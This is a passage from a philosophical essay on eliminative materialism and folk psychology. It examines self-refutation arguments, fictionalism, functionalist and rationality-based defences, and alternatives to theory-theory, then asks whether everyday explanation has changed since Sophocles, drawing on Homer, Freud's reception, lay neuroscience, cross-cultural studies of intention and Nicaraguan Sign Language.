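4. So her view refutes itself.

Paul Churchland discussed a version of this argument that concerns meaning at the end of his 1981 paper. According to this version, a spoken sentence is only noise unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If eliminativism were true, the sentence stating it would express neither, so it would be meaningless and could not be true. Churchland replied that this reasoning depends on a theory of meaning that takes beliefs for granted. Because the contradiction follows only from eliminativism and that theory together, one may reject either of them, and he would reject the theory.

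Patricia Churchland had given Paul Churchland a parallel from the seventeenth century, when people thought that a vital spirit made the difference between living and dead things. Suppose a man denies that vital spirit exists. A critic replies that if he is right, he has no vital spirit and must be dead, so his words are meaningless noise. The critic assumes that only vital spirit could keep a man alive, which the man denies. Step 2 similarly assumes that only a belief could lie behind a sincere statement.

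Devitt thinks that beliefs exist, but he agrees with the Churchlands that the self-refutation argument fails. The eliminativist expects a better theory to describe what happens when she speaks, and that theory could also describe her defence of eliminativism. She has not yet produced it, and Devitt thinks this may count heavily against her, but it makes her view implausible rather than incoherent. He considers the dispute empirical, and judges that the evidence favours the existence of beliefs "strongly, but not conclusively". The philosopher William Lycan, another opponent of eliminativism, lists self-refutation among the arguments that his case does not rely on.

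The vital spirit parallel does have a weakness. Biologists eventually explained what distinguishes living things from dead ones without mentioning vital spirit, whereas eliminativists have no comparable account of what distinguishes a statement from a noise. Baker (1987), in *Saving Belief*, warned that they risked "cognitive suicide". *The Self-Refutation Argument Against Eliminativism* (2006), a post on the philosopher Victor Reppert's blog, lists three things that she thought any replacement for the ordinary notion of assertion must do. Without mentioning what anyone's mental states are about, eliminativists must:

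- distinguish assertions from the other sounds people make;
- distinguish asserting one thing from asserting another;
- leave room for a difference between sincere assertion and lying.

One of Reppert's readers, who had mapped the leech's sense of touch for a doctoral dissertation, answered with Paul Churchland's later theory that brains represent the world by something like maps. A street map of San Diego can be more or less accurate, but it does not obviously contain any propositions. A leech guides its movements with neural maps of where something has touched its body, and hardly anyone would say that it has propositional attitudes. Knowledge could be a good fit between such a map and the world, and a liar would then be someone who knows in this sense that what she says is false.

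Reppert replied that if the brain state picks out a proposition well enough for us to tell one assertion from another, it is a belief, whether or not it looks like a sentence. If it does not, he argued, it cannot do what Baker requires. The second claim needs more support than he gives it, since nobody has shown that only states that pick out propositions can do what Baker requires. The first claim is more troubling for eliminativists, but it depends on how little a state needs to be a belief.

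### Boghossian's version

In *The Status of Content* (1990), the philosopher Paul Boghossian tried to derive the contradiction without attributing a belief to the eliminativist. His target was anyone who denies that thoughts and sentences have content, meaning that they represent things as being a certain way. A sentence with content has a truth condition, which is whatever has to be the case for it to be true. Littlejohn (2009), reviewing *Content and Justification*, a collection of Boghossian's papers, gives a simplified form of the argument. Spelled out, it runs:

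1. According to the eliminativist, every sentence of the form "S has truth condition p" is false.
2. A sentence can be false only if it has a truth condition that the world fails to meet.
3. So the sentences in step 1 have truth conditions.
4. So some sentences of the form "S has truth condition p" are true, which contradicts step 1.

The eliminativist might say instead that such sentences do not try to state facts, as some philosophers say of moral judgements. Boghossian argued that this does not help on either a deflationary or a robust account of truth. On a deflationary account, to call a sentence true is just to assert it. Any meaningful statement can then be true, so the eliminativist cannot single out a class of statements that fail to state facts. On a robust account, truth is a real property, so whether a sentence is true is a matter of fact. Whether it has a truth condition must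 then also be a matter of fact, which the eliminativist denied.

Devitt answers that no careful eliminativist would accept step 1 as it stands. The eliminativist can call the sentences defective by whatever standard her replacement theory supplies. If she judged all statements by how well the evidence supports them, for example, she could call these sentences disconfirmed. She can also use "false" in the deflationary sense, in which "true" and "false" are useful words even if they name no real property. For example, a person who has forgotten what Goldbach's conjecture says can still endorse it by calling it true. The eliminativist's claim is then that every sentence attributing a *robust* truth condition is false in the *deflationary* sense, and no contradiction follows. Barrio, in *Trascendentalismo, contenido semántico y verdad*, also concludes that Boghossian's argument is invalid.

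An eliminativist could even give up the words "true" and "false". Boghossian later argued that this position is necessarily false, but he assumed that some deflationary sense of truth is acceptable, which such an eliminativist denies.

### Mental talk as useful fiction

Boghossian raised a further problem that is harder to dismiss. Most eliminativists doubt that beliefs exist because they expect neuroscience to give the true account of behaviour. But if "true" has only its deflationary sense, a finding about the brain is true in the same way as the claim that some comedian is funny. The eliminativist then seems unable to say what she wants to say, which is that neuroscience describes reality and folk psychology does not.

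Parent (2024), in *Ontology After Folk Psychology*, tries to solve this with mental fictionalism, the view that we should treat talk about minds as a kind of storytelling. "Santa Claus wears a red suit" is acceptable if it is short for "According to folklore, Santa Claus wears a red suit". Parent recommends that eliminativists understand "Beliefs and desires cause some actions" in the same way. He does not claim that ordinary speakers mean it this way.

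To make the idea precise, let F be a written-out version of folk psychology, and let F ⊢ "p" mean that the sentence "p" follows from F by formal rules that a computer could apply. Whenever people cannot manage without mental talk, a sentence "p" about the mind obeys the rule:

"p" is true ⇔ F ⊢ "p"

In every other situation, "p" is true if and only if p. So an eliminativist can deny in a philosophy seminar that beliefs exist and still tell a friend that Biden believes Trump lost. Folklore contains nothing about Biden, but F can include the principle that the winner of a contest normally believes she has won. That principle and the fact that Biden won together yield the sentence about Biden's belief. The eliminativist can still distinguish neuroscience from folk psychology, because when she says that the chemical messenger GABA is present at a synapse, she is not reporting what follows from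 a story.

*Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide* discusses the charge that fictionalism also refutes itself. Pretending and telling stories seem to require the states that the fictionalist denies. Several fictionalists, including Joyce, the paper's author, respond by extending the Churchlands' reply to the same charge against eliminativism. They expect a future science to describe storytelling in other terms.

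Parent sketches how such a science might describe affirming a sentence. A speaker affirms a sentence if she is disposed to utter it in the conditions that explain why people keep using it. These conditions may be rare, just as hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, yet fertilisation explains why bodies keep producing sperm. People might use a sentence mostly to lie, although it stays in use only because it sometimes informs a listener. This begins to meet Baker's demand for a difference between sincerity and lying, but Parent still needs an account of informing that does not mention what anyone thinks.

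Parent acknowledges that fictionalism also has a drawback. If no sentence represents anything, then the sentences of neuroscience do not represent the brain, and the eliminativist cannot be a full realist about anything. This is a large concession for someone whose doubts about belief began with confidence in neuroscience.

On this view, folk psychology could make progress even if there were no beliefs, because people could revise the story to give better predictions without having to suppose that it had become truer. Evidence that everyday explanation has improved would then refute the charge of stagnation but not eliminativism.

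### How little it might take to have a belief

A different defence starts from how little common sense says about beliefs. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit presented it in *In Defence of Folk Psychology* (1990). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To have beliefs and desires is to have states that fill certain roles. What people perceive affects their beliefs, for instance, and beliefs combine with desires to produce action.
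2. Common sense leaves open what fills these roles. It could be almost anything in the brain, and neuroscientists need not have a name for it.
3. We already know from ordinary experience that people have states that fill the roles.
4. So we already know that people have beliefs and desires, and neuroscientists can only tell us more about what those states are.

A simpler version of the argument does without inner states. It equates believing that the train leaves at six with being disposed to utter the sentence "The train leaves at six" in suitable circumstances. People plainly have such dispositions, so on this view they have beliefs. Jackson and Pettit reject this version because, as functionalists, they hold that a belief must cause behaviour in the right way. If a man's skull contained only a radio receiver, through which a distant operator controlled everything he said and did, he could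 have the same dispositions to utter sentences as anyone else, but the states that explained his behaviour would belong to the operator. The simpler version also leaves out animals and infants, and it makes belief useless for explaining why people say what they say.

The man with the receiver also shows that evidence could overturn step 3 in principle. If surgeons opened people's heads and found nothing but receivers, we would have to conclude that those people had no beliefs of their own. So the argument still allows that evidence could show beliefs to be absent, but it makes their absence extremely unlikely, because nobody seriously expects neuroscientists to find that people's own states play no part in producing their behavior.

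Paul Churchland had answered arguments of this type in advance, pointing out in 1981 that the same method could save discredited theories. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. A supporter could redefine "full of phlogiston" as a role, so that anything disposed to burn counted as full of it, and then claim that phlogiston had been real all along. Churchland said functionalists could have defended any "haywire network of internal states" that our ancestors happened to believe in.

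His objection works against phlogiston because chemists had said much more about it than that it makes things burn. They also thought, wrongly, that it was a substance that left the burning material. Whether the objection works against belief depends on what people mean when they say that someone believes something. If they mean only that the person has some state that is sensitive to evidence and guides action, Jackson and Pettit's argument is very strong. If they also mean that beliefs are separate items that can act one at a time, as some eliminativists maintain, then Jackson and Pettit have left out a part of the role that nothing might turn out to fill.

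Sharlow, in *As True as "You Think"*, defends belief with even weaker assumptions. If a child bounces a ball and says "I'm thinking", adults will tell him that this is called bouncing a ball. If he works out on his fingers that two plus three makes five, they will agree that he has been thinking. Children learn in this way which situations the word applies to. Sharlow concludes that "thinking" picks out a real class of situations, even if they have nothing in common that would interest a neuroscientist.

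This argument protects too little, because people once learned in the same way which situations to call demonic possession, and those situations were real although the demons were not. Sharlow admits that his argument protects only part of folk psychology. To protect statements about mental causes, he suggests that "cause" may have a special sense when people say that a desire caused an action, just as "heavy" means one thing when we compare two dumbbells and another when we say that gold is heavier than water. A defender who accepts this no longer disagrees with Churchland about whether desires produce behaviour in the way people suppose.

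Jackson and Pettit's argument is more useful because the states it defends produce behaviour. It is probably the best reason to think that no discovery in neuroscience will show beliefs to be unreal. But it does not answer the charge that folk psychology has stagnated, because the roles it relies on are so basic that Sophocles would have recognised them.

### Rationality as a standard

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett both held that to attribute beliefs to someone is to interpret her as largely rational. Suppose a woman opens an umbrella under a clear sky. We look for attitudes that would make this sensible, and decide that she wants shade or is checking the umbrella for holes. Without some further sign, we would not suppose that she believes umbrellas make the sky blue. Defenders of folk psychology can argue from this as follows:

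1. To find out what someone believes and wants, we must look for attitudes that make most of what she says and does reasonable.
2. So standards of rationality help to determine what she believes.
3. Neuroscientists describe what happens in brains, and their theories contain no standards of rationality.
4. So no theory in neuroscience could do the work of folk psychology or show that it is mistaken.

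Davidson also drew on these ideas for his anomalous monism, which denies that strict laws connect mental events with physical ones. Dennett put more weight on prediction. In his account, we adopt a stance towards a person or machine by assuming it will do what is rational given its information and goals, and then we see whether it does.

Churchland's reply begins with another comparison to physics. One law of folk psychology is that a person who believes p, and believes that if p then q, will also believe q, barring confusion or distraction. With B for believing, as before:

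∀x ∀p ∀q [ ( B(x, p) ∧ B(x, p → q) ) → B(x, q) ]

He compares it with the classical gas law, which gives the temperature of a quantity μ of gas from its pressure P, its volume V and a constant R:

∀x ∀P ∀V ∀μ [ ( Pressure(x, P) ∧ Volume(x, V) ∧ Quantity(x, μ) ) → Temperature(x, PV/μR) ]

Logic plays the same role in the first law as arithmetic does in the second, and nobody thinks the arithmetic makes the gas law a standard that gases ought to meet. Churchland concludes that the psychological law seems normative only because we admire people who reason that way. We do not admire everything that folk psychology predicts. For example, it predicts that people will usually be devastated when they learn they cannot have something they desperately want, and no one considers this an ideal.

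This is a good reply to anyone who thinks logical relations alone make a law normative, but it does not fully answer Davidson, whose point concerns how we find out what people believe. A chemist can measure the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas separately and discover that it departs from the ideal gas law. We cannot measure beliefs separately in this way. If a woman seems to accept p and "if p then q" but denies q, we will often decide that we misunderstood her. Churchland could say that this is exactly what is wrong with folk psychology, since its users can protect its laws by reinterpreting the people who seem to break them.

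He also replies that folk psychology attributes only a "very minimal and truncated rationality" to people, so their failure to live up to an ideal of rationality cannot account for everything the theory leaves unexplained. He doubts that the best account of good thinking will be about sentences and the relations between them. Language appeared late in the history of the brain, and he expects a mature neuroscience to give us better standards for judging thought.

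Even if Davidson is right about interpretation, it does not follow that beliefs exist. A priest may have strict rules for deciding which demon has possessed someone, but those rules do not show that demons exist. Dennett's version comes closer to showing that beliefs exist, because for him a creature has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts what it does. But then evidence matters, because someone has to check how well the stance predicts.

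The stagnation charge can also apply to an ideal of good reasoning. Logicians and statisticians have greatly revised the standards of good reasoning since antiquity, so the ideal has improved among specialists. This does not show whether ordinary people now hold one another to better standards.

### If folk psychology is not a theory

Some philosophers reply to Churchland that he has misunderstood what folk psychology is:

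1. The charges of falsity and stagnation apply to theories.
2. People understand one another mainly by some means other than a theory.
3. So Churchland's case misses what people actually do.

Lycan thinks that this argument, if it worked, would undercut every known defence of eliminativism, although it would not directly show that it is false. He does not use the argument himself, because he accepts theory-theory. Churchland has a reply. When the philosopher Barbara Hannan objected in 1993 that folk psychology has many functions unlike those of a scientific theory, he answered that she had a "narrow and cartoonish conception" of theories. By then he thought of understanding as the activation of learned patterns in a network of neurons, and he regarded putting it into words as secondary. On a definition this broad, most skills involve a theory, but it is less clear what would make such a theory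 false.

Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman developed simulation theory as a rival account in the 1980s. Adam Morton describes how a simulation might work in *Folk psychology does not exist*. In his example, you want to catch a woman who is coming down the stairs into a hotel lobby, which she could leave by a door on the left or one on the right. You see obstacles in front of the left door and, without thinking, head for the right. You have chosen a route as you would for yourself, but starting from her position, and treated the result as a prediction of what she will do.

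People may learn to do this by planning for themselves. Someone who works out what she would do if a pan of oil caught fire is using her own decision-making on an imaginary situation, without acting on the decision. To predict what another person will do, she need only imagine that person's situation instead of her own.

If people rely on simulation, there may be no principles that could have improved since Sophocles. Our predictions would keep up with cultural change automatically, because we would be using minds shaped by the same culture as the people we predict. People could still become better simulators by learning more about lives unlike their own, so we can ask whether their success has stagnated even if they have no theory that could. Simulation also doesn't guarantee that beliefs exist, since a person who simulates a friend still attributes beliefs to him, and that attribution could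 be false.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), Daniel Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis holds that people understand one another by constructing a certain kind of narrative. Children may learn to do this from the stories adults tell them, many of which show how a character's circumstances lead to thoughts and the thoughts to actions. Hutto also thinks that philosophers exaggerate how often people need such explanations, because knowing how people usually behave is often enough, as with the motorist at the red light. On this account, stagnation would mean that people today have no better stock of stories than the Greeks had, or are no better at using them. A culture could acquire new kinds of story without changing its basic ideas of belief and desire.

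Tadeusz Zawidzki's more radical suggestion, which he calls mindshaping, is that people can understand one another largely because they first make one another easier to understand. Parents teach children to give reasons for what they do, people imitate those around them, and communities punish behaviour that makes no sense to them. Morton makes a similar point, which he credits to Martin Kusch, that we all learn to act in ways others can cope with because we dislike unpredictable people. The limits of a community's methods for understanding people may then go unnoticed, because its members have learned to avoid behaviour that would expose those limits.

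People adjust their behaviour to suit those who interpret them, which would explain how an unchanged folk psychology could go on working for centuries. This mindshaping also complicates any measurement of progress. If people today predict one another better than people once did, this might be because modern schools and laws have made behaviour more uniform. Folk psychology would then have become more successful without giving anyone more insight. And if mindshaping works by getting people to form intentions and keep to them, it gives some support to the view that intentions are real, since folk psychology would have helped to create them.

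Morton doubts that any of these accounts has a single thing to describe. His examples of what folk psychology is supposed to do include choosing a stranger to ask for directions, working out whether a shop assistant saw you steal something, and judging whether house buyers will still pay high prices in five years. He thinks people manage such situations with a loose collection of abilities. One person's mood can infect another, for instance, without either forming a belief about it. The ability to recognise danger works on landslides and alligators as well as on people. *The functions of folk psychology* identifies a related assumption in the debate, that people use one mental mechanism both to predict and to explain behaviour.

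According to Morton, the vocabulary of belief and desire holds these abilities together but is rarely enough by itself to predict what someone will do. Suppose you predict that a colleague who likes scenery will take the train downtown because the view is better than from the bus. You have already ruled out hitchhiking and running, probably without noticing, and you may be unable to say why. The vocabulary is also less exact than it looks. A man whose car has broken down on a wet night wants to get home dry, and he also wants his lottery ticket to win five million dollars. He would walk ten miles in the rain for the money, so in one sense he wants the money more. But he will only shrug if the ticket loses, and he will be dismayed if he cannot get home.

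If Morton is right, nobody can say whether folk psychology has stagnated without specifying which part they mean. People may be no better at catching someone else's mood than they were in ancient Athens, while the vocabulary has grown richer. Some abilities may even have declined. Morton thinks philosophers should try to improve the vocabulary, which would be pointless if it could not make progress. His view also weakens Churchland's argument from the laws that Churchland wrote down. Morton complains that no one has stated the theory people supposedly use, and that philosophers who try end up describing rational choice instead.

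Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat*, compare folk psychology to a collection of technologies. They accept that something might replace it, but they think people would replace it as they replace tools, with a method that they could use in daily life and that worked better than asking what people believe and want. Neuroscience may not supply such a method, however accurate it becomes. By Churchland's own estimate, it takes about 100 million numbers to describe the state of a typical specialised system in the brain at one moment. Similarly, physicists have had a better theory than Newton's for over a century, but the language of Newtonian physics is still in use.

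## Whether everyday explanation has changed: old texts, other cultures and a new language

Paul Churchland named Sophocles when he accused folk psychology of stagnation, but he did not discuss any of the plays. Anyone can check his comparison by taking an explanation from one of the plays and asking what a person today would add.

### An explanation in Sophocles

In *Women of Trachis*, which Sophocles wrote in the fifth century BC, Deianeira learns that her husband Heracles has sent home a captive woman, Iole, because he is in love with her. Years earlier a dying centaur, Nessus, told Deianeira that his blood would stop Heracles from ever loving another woman more than her. She smears the blood on a robe and sends it to Heracles as a gift. But Heracles had shot Nessus with a poisoned arrow, so the blood is deadly, and the robe eats into Heracles' flesh. Their son Hyllus sees this and accuses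 his mother of murder. She leaves without a word and kills herself. Hyllus hears from people in the house what she had meant to do only after she is dead.

Near the end of the play, Hyllus explains Deianeira's act to his father, Heracles, who is dying and furious with her. Hyllus says she meant well but did wrong. She had seen the new bride in the house and thought she was using a love charm. Heracles asks who in Trachis knows such drugs, and Hyllus answers that Nessus persuaded her long ago to use this one.

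Churchland's law of action fits the explanation well. Write d for Deianeira, p for Heracles loving her again and q for her sending the robe:

( D(d, p) ∧ B(d, q → p) ∧ A(d, q) ) → M(d, q)

She wanted p, believed that q would bring it about and was able to send the robe, so she sent it. Her belief was false, so q happened without p. Hyllus also explains what the law leaves out, tracing her desire to the sight of Iole and her belief to a lie. A modern reader can follow every step. Even his earlier mistake is familiar, because he had inferred from the terrible result that his mother intended it. The content of the passage therefore supports Churchland.

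It is much weaker evidence about success. Sophocles was writing fiction, so he could make Hyllus's second explanation correct. Real Athenians also argued about such cases. In a speech that Antiphon, a contemporary of Sophocles, wrote for a murder trial, a young man accuses his stepmother of having his father poisoned. He says she did it through another woman, who served the drink thinking it was a love potion. Only the prosecution's side survives, and nobody knows the verdict or whether the accusation was true. To compare the Greeks' success with ours, we would need a large number of their explanations and an independent way to tell which were correct. No surviving collection of texts provides both.

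The play also contains explanations that few people would give today. The chorus says that Aphrodite has brought all this about. Deianeira excuses Heracles by saying that love is a sickness and that even the gods obey it. In the last line, a speaker attributes everything that has happened to Zeus. Churchland can set these remarks aside by saying that Greek folk psychology was only *essentially* the same as ours. But if the Greeks meant such remarks literally, they had a second way of explaining the same actions, which most people have since given up.

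### Whether Homer's heroes had minds

Homer's poems are probably two or three centuries older than Sophocles' plays, so they also fall within the "two or three thousand years" in which Churchland saw no advance. The German classicist Bruno Snell thought the Greeks made an enormous advance in those first few centuries. In *The Discovery of the Mind* (1946), he pointed out that Homer has no word for the mind as a whole. Homer instead uses *thymos* for what stirs people to feel and act, *noos* for what takes in a situation and forms plans, and *psyche* for what leaves a person at death and seems to do very little before then. Snell compared these to separate organs. He also noticed that a god often appears when a Homeric hero changes course, and concluded that Homer's people did not see themselves as the source of their own decisions. In his view, the Greeks discovered later that people make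 their own decisions, and this idea is fully present only in tragedy.

The philosopher Bernard Williams replied in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) that Snell had been looking for a picture of the self that later philosophers and theologians developed, a unified soul with a will that gives orders. When Snell didn't find this picture in Homer, he concluded that Homer had no concept of a unified mind. Williams argued that *thymos* and *noos* in Homer are unified by the person who has them. In the *Iliad*, for example, Odysseus is alone among the Trojans and asks himself whether to run. He considers the disgrace of running and the danger of staying, and he stays.

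The gods do not replace such thinking either, because they often intervene by giving someone a reason. When Achilles is drawing his sword to kill Agamemnon, Athena tells him he will receive three times as many gifts later if he holds back, and he decides it is better to obey. Homer could also distinguish what people do from what they mean to do. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus leaves a storeroom door open by mistake, and his enemies get weapons from it. He says the fault is his alone, although he clearly never meant to arm them.

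The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes the book's aim as distinguishing what we think about ethics "from what we think that we think". Snell failed to make this distinction when he mistakenly compared Homer's practice with a modern *theory* of the self rather than with modern practice. People today also say that their heart wants one thing and their head another, and nobody infers that they have no concept of a whole person.

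Williams has the stronger argument, because an idea can guide what people say and do without having a word of its own. Snell could still be right that Homer's audience imagined the workings of the mind differently. If Williams is right, though, folk psychology has had the same basic content for even longer than Churchland said. Williams drew a very different conclusion from this than Churchland did. He thought every society needs the ideas of cause, intention, state of mind and a response to what someone has done, because people everywhere act and have to deal with the results. He also thought there is no single correct way of fitting these ideas together. On this view, the basic concepts would stay the same while their use could change a great deal.

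### Angry winds

The Greeks of Sophocles' time sacrificed to gods they believed controlled the sea and the winds. People later stopped explaining the weather this way. Churchland calls this change a retreat, but it happened in the same two or three thousand years in which he saw no advance. Someone who stops expecting a sacrifice to calm a storm has changed the explanations she accepts, and her expectations about the weather have become more accurate.

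Whether this was a failure of the theory depends on which part was wrong. The sailors were wrong about which things have fears and desires. Churchland's laws are conditional, so a sea that fears nothing is not a counterexample to his law about fear. Giving up animism therefore corrected the scope of folk psychology without changing its principles.

Churchland's point about confidence is stronger. For thousands of years people sincerely explained storms by moods and did not notice that the explanations were failing. The feeling that an explanation fits is therefore poor evidence that the states it mentions exist. In *Personhood and neuroscience*, Martha Farah and Andrea Heberlein propose that people are born with a brain system that automatically treats something as a person whenever it has a human-like face or body, or seems to respond to what happens. Such a system could explain this mistake.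 They also argue that the concept of a person matches no real category in the world.

If there is such a system, we would expect animism when the wrong things set it off. It would not follow that the system is also wrong about human beings. Hyllus misjudged his mother, but he corrected himself after hearing what she had said and done. People can check their explanations of one another in this way, however imperfectly, but they had no such way to learn that the sea had not been angry.

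### Character, circumstances and hidden motives

Horgan and Woodward thought it at least arguable that everyday explanation had improved in recent centuries, and they gave two examples. In one, they conjectured that Europeans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were much more likely to explain behaviour by lasting character traits, whereas Europeans in the twentieth century often appealed to the person's situation. As evidence of this change, they suggested comparing Jane Austen with the twentieth-century American novelist John Barth. To show that it was an improvement, they cited a 1980 book by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, which drew on experiments in which circumstances affected behaviour more than people expected.

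Two novelists are a very small sample, and Barth's experimental fiction is poor evidence of how people around him talked. The Greeks also used both kinds of explanation. Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus described thirty types of character, such as the flatterer and the chatterbox, while Hyllus explains his mother's actions by the arrival of a rival in her house. So if anything has changed, it is how often people give each kind of explanation. To establish that, someone would have to count explanations in letters, diaries or court records from different centuries.

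The book by Nisbett and Ross also contains evidence for both sides. One of its main themes is that ordinary people rely too much on character and overlook the situation. If their students in the 1970s were still making this mistake, the improvement Horgan and Woodward had in mind cannot have gone very far.

Their other example is the "greater willingness, in contemporary culture, to appeal to unconscious beliefs and motivations". They qualify it with "perhaps", but there is better evidence for this change. In the 1950s the social psychologist Serge Moscovici questioned people in France about psychoanalysis and studied how newspapers and magazines wrote about it. His results, published in 1961, showed that a simplified version of Freud's theory had become part of common sense. People described a conscious and an unconscious part of the mind, with repression acting between them and producing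 "complexes". They generally left out libido, the sexual energy that Freud had put at the centre of the theory.

Moscovici thought that people make a strange idea familiar by attaching it to something they already know, a process he called anchoring. For example, some of the people he studied compared a session with an analyst to confession. O'Connor and Joffe (2013), in *How has neuroscience affected lay understandings of personhood?*, note that research from several other traditions also supports the idea that people interpret science in ways that suit their existing beliefs.

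The new vocabulary also changed how people explained and predicted behavior. A person who has learned about complexes may decide that a boastful colleague secretly feels inferior, and may expect him to react badly to mild criticism. The general idea of a hidden desire was older. Plato wrote in the *Republic* that even respectable people have lawless desires that emerge in their dreams, but he did not claim that the mind actively keeps such desires out of awareness.

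Whether it was an improvement is much less clear. People sometimes do not know why they acted, and then it helps to look past what they say. But psychologists still dispute whether repression happens as Freud described, and explanations that appeal to unconscious motives are hard to correct. Hyllus dropped the charge of murder once he knew what his mother had believed. If he had suspected her of an unconscious wish to kill Heracles, he could have gone on accusing her whatever he learned.

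The example also causes trouble for eliminativists. *Two Heads*, Macfarquhar's (2007) *New Yorker* profile of the Churchlands, retraces the reasoning that led Paul Churchland to his view. Folk psychology had already "suffered corrections", she writes, such as the discovery of repressed motives and memories, so more were likely to follow. Past corrections are a sensible reason to expect future change, but corrections this large also show that folk psychology has changed since Sophocles.

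### What people have taken from brain science

Patricia Churchland gave more recent examples when Mölder asked her whether everyday concepts of the mind were already changing. People now say that their declarative memory (memory for facts and events) is bad but their skill memory is good, a distinction that comes from research on two different parts of the brain. Many know that addiction to cocaine or nicotine changes the brain's reward system, and that a placebo works partly through the brain's own opioids. When she was a child, people called any mental problem a "nervous breakdown", a phrase nobody uses now. Mölder suggested hysteria as another example, and Churchland agreed that no reputable psychiatrist diagnoses it any more. She called these changes small and slow but real, and added that a psycholinguist would have to establish how ordinary vocabulary changes.

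Her examples vary in value. The distinction between kinds of memory is a clear improvement for anyone who uses it properly, because it leads them to expect that a man who forgets what he did yesterday may still play the piano well. The decline of "nervous breakdown" shows only that people stopped using a phrase, and they may have replaced it with a more precise idea or another vague one. Hysteria mainly illustrates a change among psychiatrists. She also mentions the terms "left brain" and "right brain", and concedes that people do not always use them knowledgeably. None of these changes requires anyone to stop explaining actions by beliefs and desires.

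O'Connor and Joffe reviewed research on how far neuroscience had changed ordinary ideas about people, and found much less change than many commentators had announced. In one survey, only 10 per cent of respondents said they were very aware of the uses of brain imaging, and 17 per cent were unaware of them. These figures may overstate public awareness, because the researchers had advertised the survey on science blogs. In focus groups, people said they were interested in the brain but seldom explained behaviour entirely by what happens in it. Teenagers agreed that research on the teenage brain was important but dismissed it as boring or irrelevant to them. People also still held others responsible for their actions when researchers described those actions as having causes in the brain.

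Patients were a partial exception. Of 72 people with major depression, 92 per cent said they would want a brain scan to diagnose it if that were possible, and 76 per cent thought a scan would help them understand their state of mind. In another study, twelve people with mood disorders firmly endorsed the idea of a chemical imbalance, partly because it seemed to explain their condition objectively, without blaming them. But patients usually combined such ideas with older ones. Some people with brain tumours thought of the brain as containing their self and also as "just another organ" that happened to be diseased.

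People have also used neuroscience to support values they already held. O'Connor and Joffe later asked members of the public what "brain research" brought to mind. Many mentioned brain training and worried that they were not making full use of their brains, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. This looks like an old concern with self-improvement, now expressed in terms of the brain.

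O'Connor and Joffe also found that new explanations can worsen people's attitudes. Those who attribute mental illness to biology tend to blame patients less, but also to fear them more, consider them more dangerous and keep a greater distance from them. So Patricia Churchland's remark about addiction does not settle whether people now understand addicts better. They may have replaced the crude idea that addicts are weak with another crude idea, that they are a different kind of person.

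Surveys and interviews can show that people have heard of an idea and are willing to endorse it, but they are a poor guide to what people rely on when they must quickly decide why a friend is late. Nearly all the research in the review also came from wealthy Western countries, and none is more recent than 2013.

### Intentions in ten societies

Comparing cultures is one way to find out how much folk psychology can vary, although no living society can stand in for a past one. Anthropologists have reported that people in several Pacific societies follow "mental opacity norms", which discourage speculation about why others act as they do, at least in some contexts. These norms don't show that people have no idea what others are thinking, since a rule against guessing at other people's reasons would be unnecessary if nobody were inclined to guess. But the norms could affect how much practice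 people get at giving explanations, and what they do with the ones they arrive at.

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) compared the moral judgements of 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small-scale farmers, including the Hadza, the Himba and the villagers of Yasawa in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

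Each participant heard four short stories about someone who hit another person, poisoned a village well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the person acted on purpose, and in others by accident, for example by taking someone else's bag for their own. Two further versions gave the person either a motive for the act or a motive for avoiding it. Participants then judged on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment and what others would think of them.

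Across all the societies, an intention or a motive made the odds of a judgement one point harsher about five times higher. The effect varied widely by story, with a factor of 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo. Among the societies, the effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, while intentions had no significant overall effect in Yasawa or among the Himba.

Barrett and colleagues also asked about excuses for hitting someone. People in almost every society, Yasawa included, largely excused a man who did it in self-defence or to reach water to put out a fire. Nowhere did people excuse a man because he sincerely thought it was right to hit the weak to toughen them up. Societies differed most over insanity and honest mistakes, such as hitting someone to stop a fight that was really a game. These were strong excuses in the two Western communities and no excuse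 in Yasawa. Hyllus offers Heracles the excuse of an honest mistake when he says that Deianeira mistook a poison for a charm. People in Los Angeles would probably have thought this a strong excuse. Heracles never says whether he accepts it.

The results fit Williams's idea that every society has the concept of intention but uses it in its own way. Barrett and colleagues conjecture that the strong Western emphasis on intention comes from norms that developed within the last few millennia, perhaps because strangers in large societies have to settle disputes by explicit standards of evidence. If they are right, an important part of how people use folk psychology has changed during the period Churchland describes as stagnant, though whether it has improved is as much a moral question as a factual one.

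The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that the study had measured moral judgement. In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, he pointed out that the Yasawans gave almost the same mild answer to every story. They may have thought that pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to reply. He also objected that the theft in the story takes place among strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know one another. Earlier research had found that they consider it more acceptable to steal from tourist resorts than from fellow villagers.

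Clark Barrett replied that some or even all of the variation might come from differences in how people interpreted the stories. He and his colleagues had chosen to compare many societies rather than study one or two in depth, and had deliberately avoided inventing an explanation for each result. His reply weakens the finding, particularly for Yasawa. The study was also about blame, and a person can know that a man took the wrong bag by accident and still blame him.

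### A new language in Nicaragua

In Nicaragua, researchers have watched a community acquire new ways of talking about the mind. Before the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans grew up without a sign language and used their own gestures to communicate with their families. Then a school for special education in Managua brought many deaf children together, and they began to create what is now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. Each new group of children learned the language from older ones and made it more complex. Older signers did not adopt all these additions, so their signing represents an earlier stage of the language (Kocab, 2017). Researchers can therefore compare two stages by testing signers of different ages in the same year.

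In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested adults who had learned the early form of the language as children, and adolescents and young adults who had learned a richer form. To find out how the signers talked about the mind, the researchers asked them to describe short videos designed to bring out talk of mental states, such as what a character thinks.

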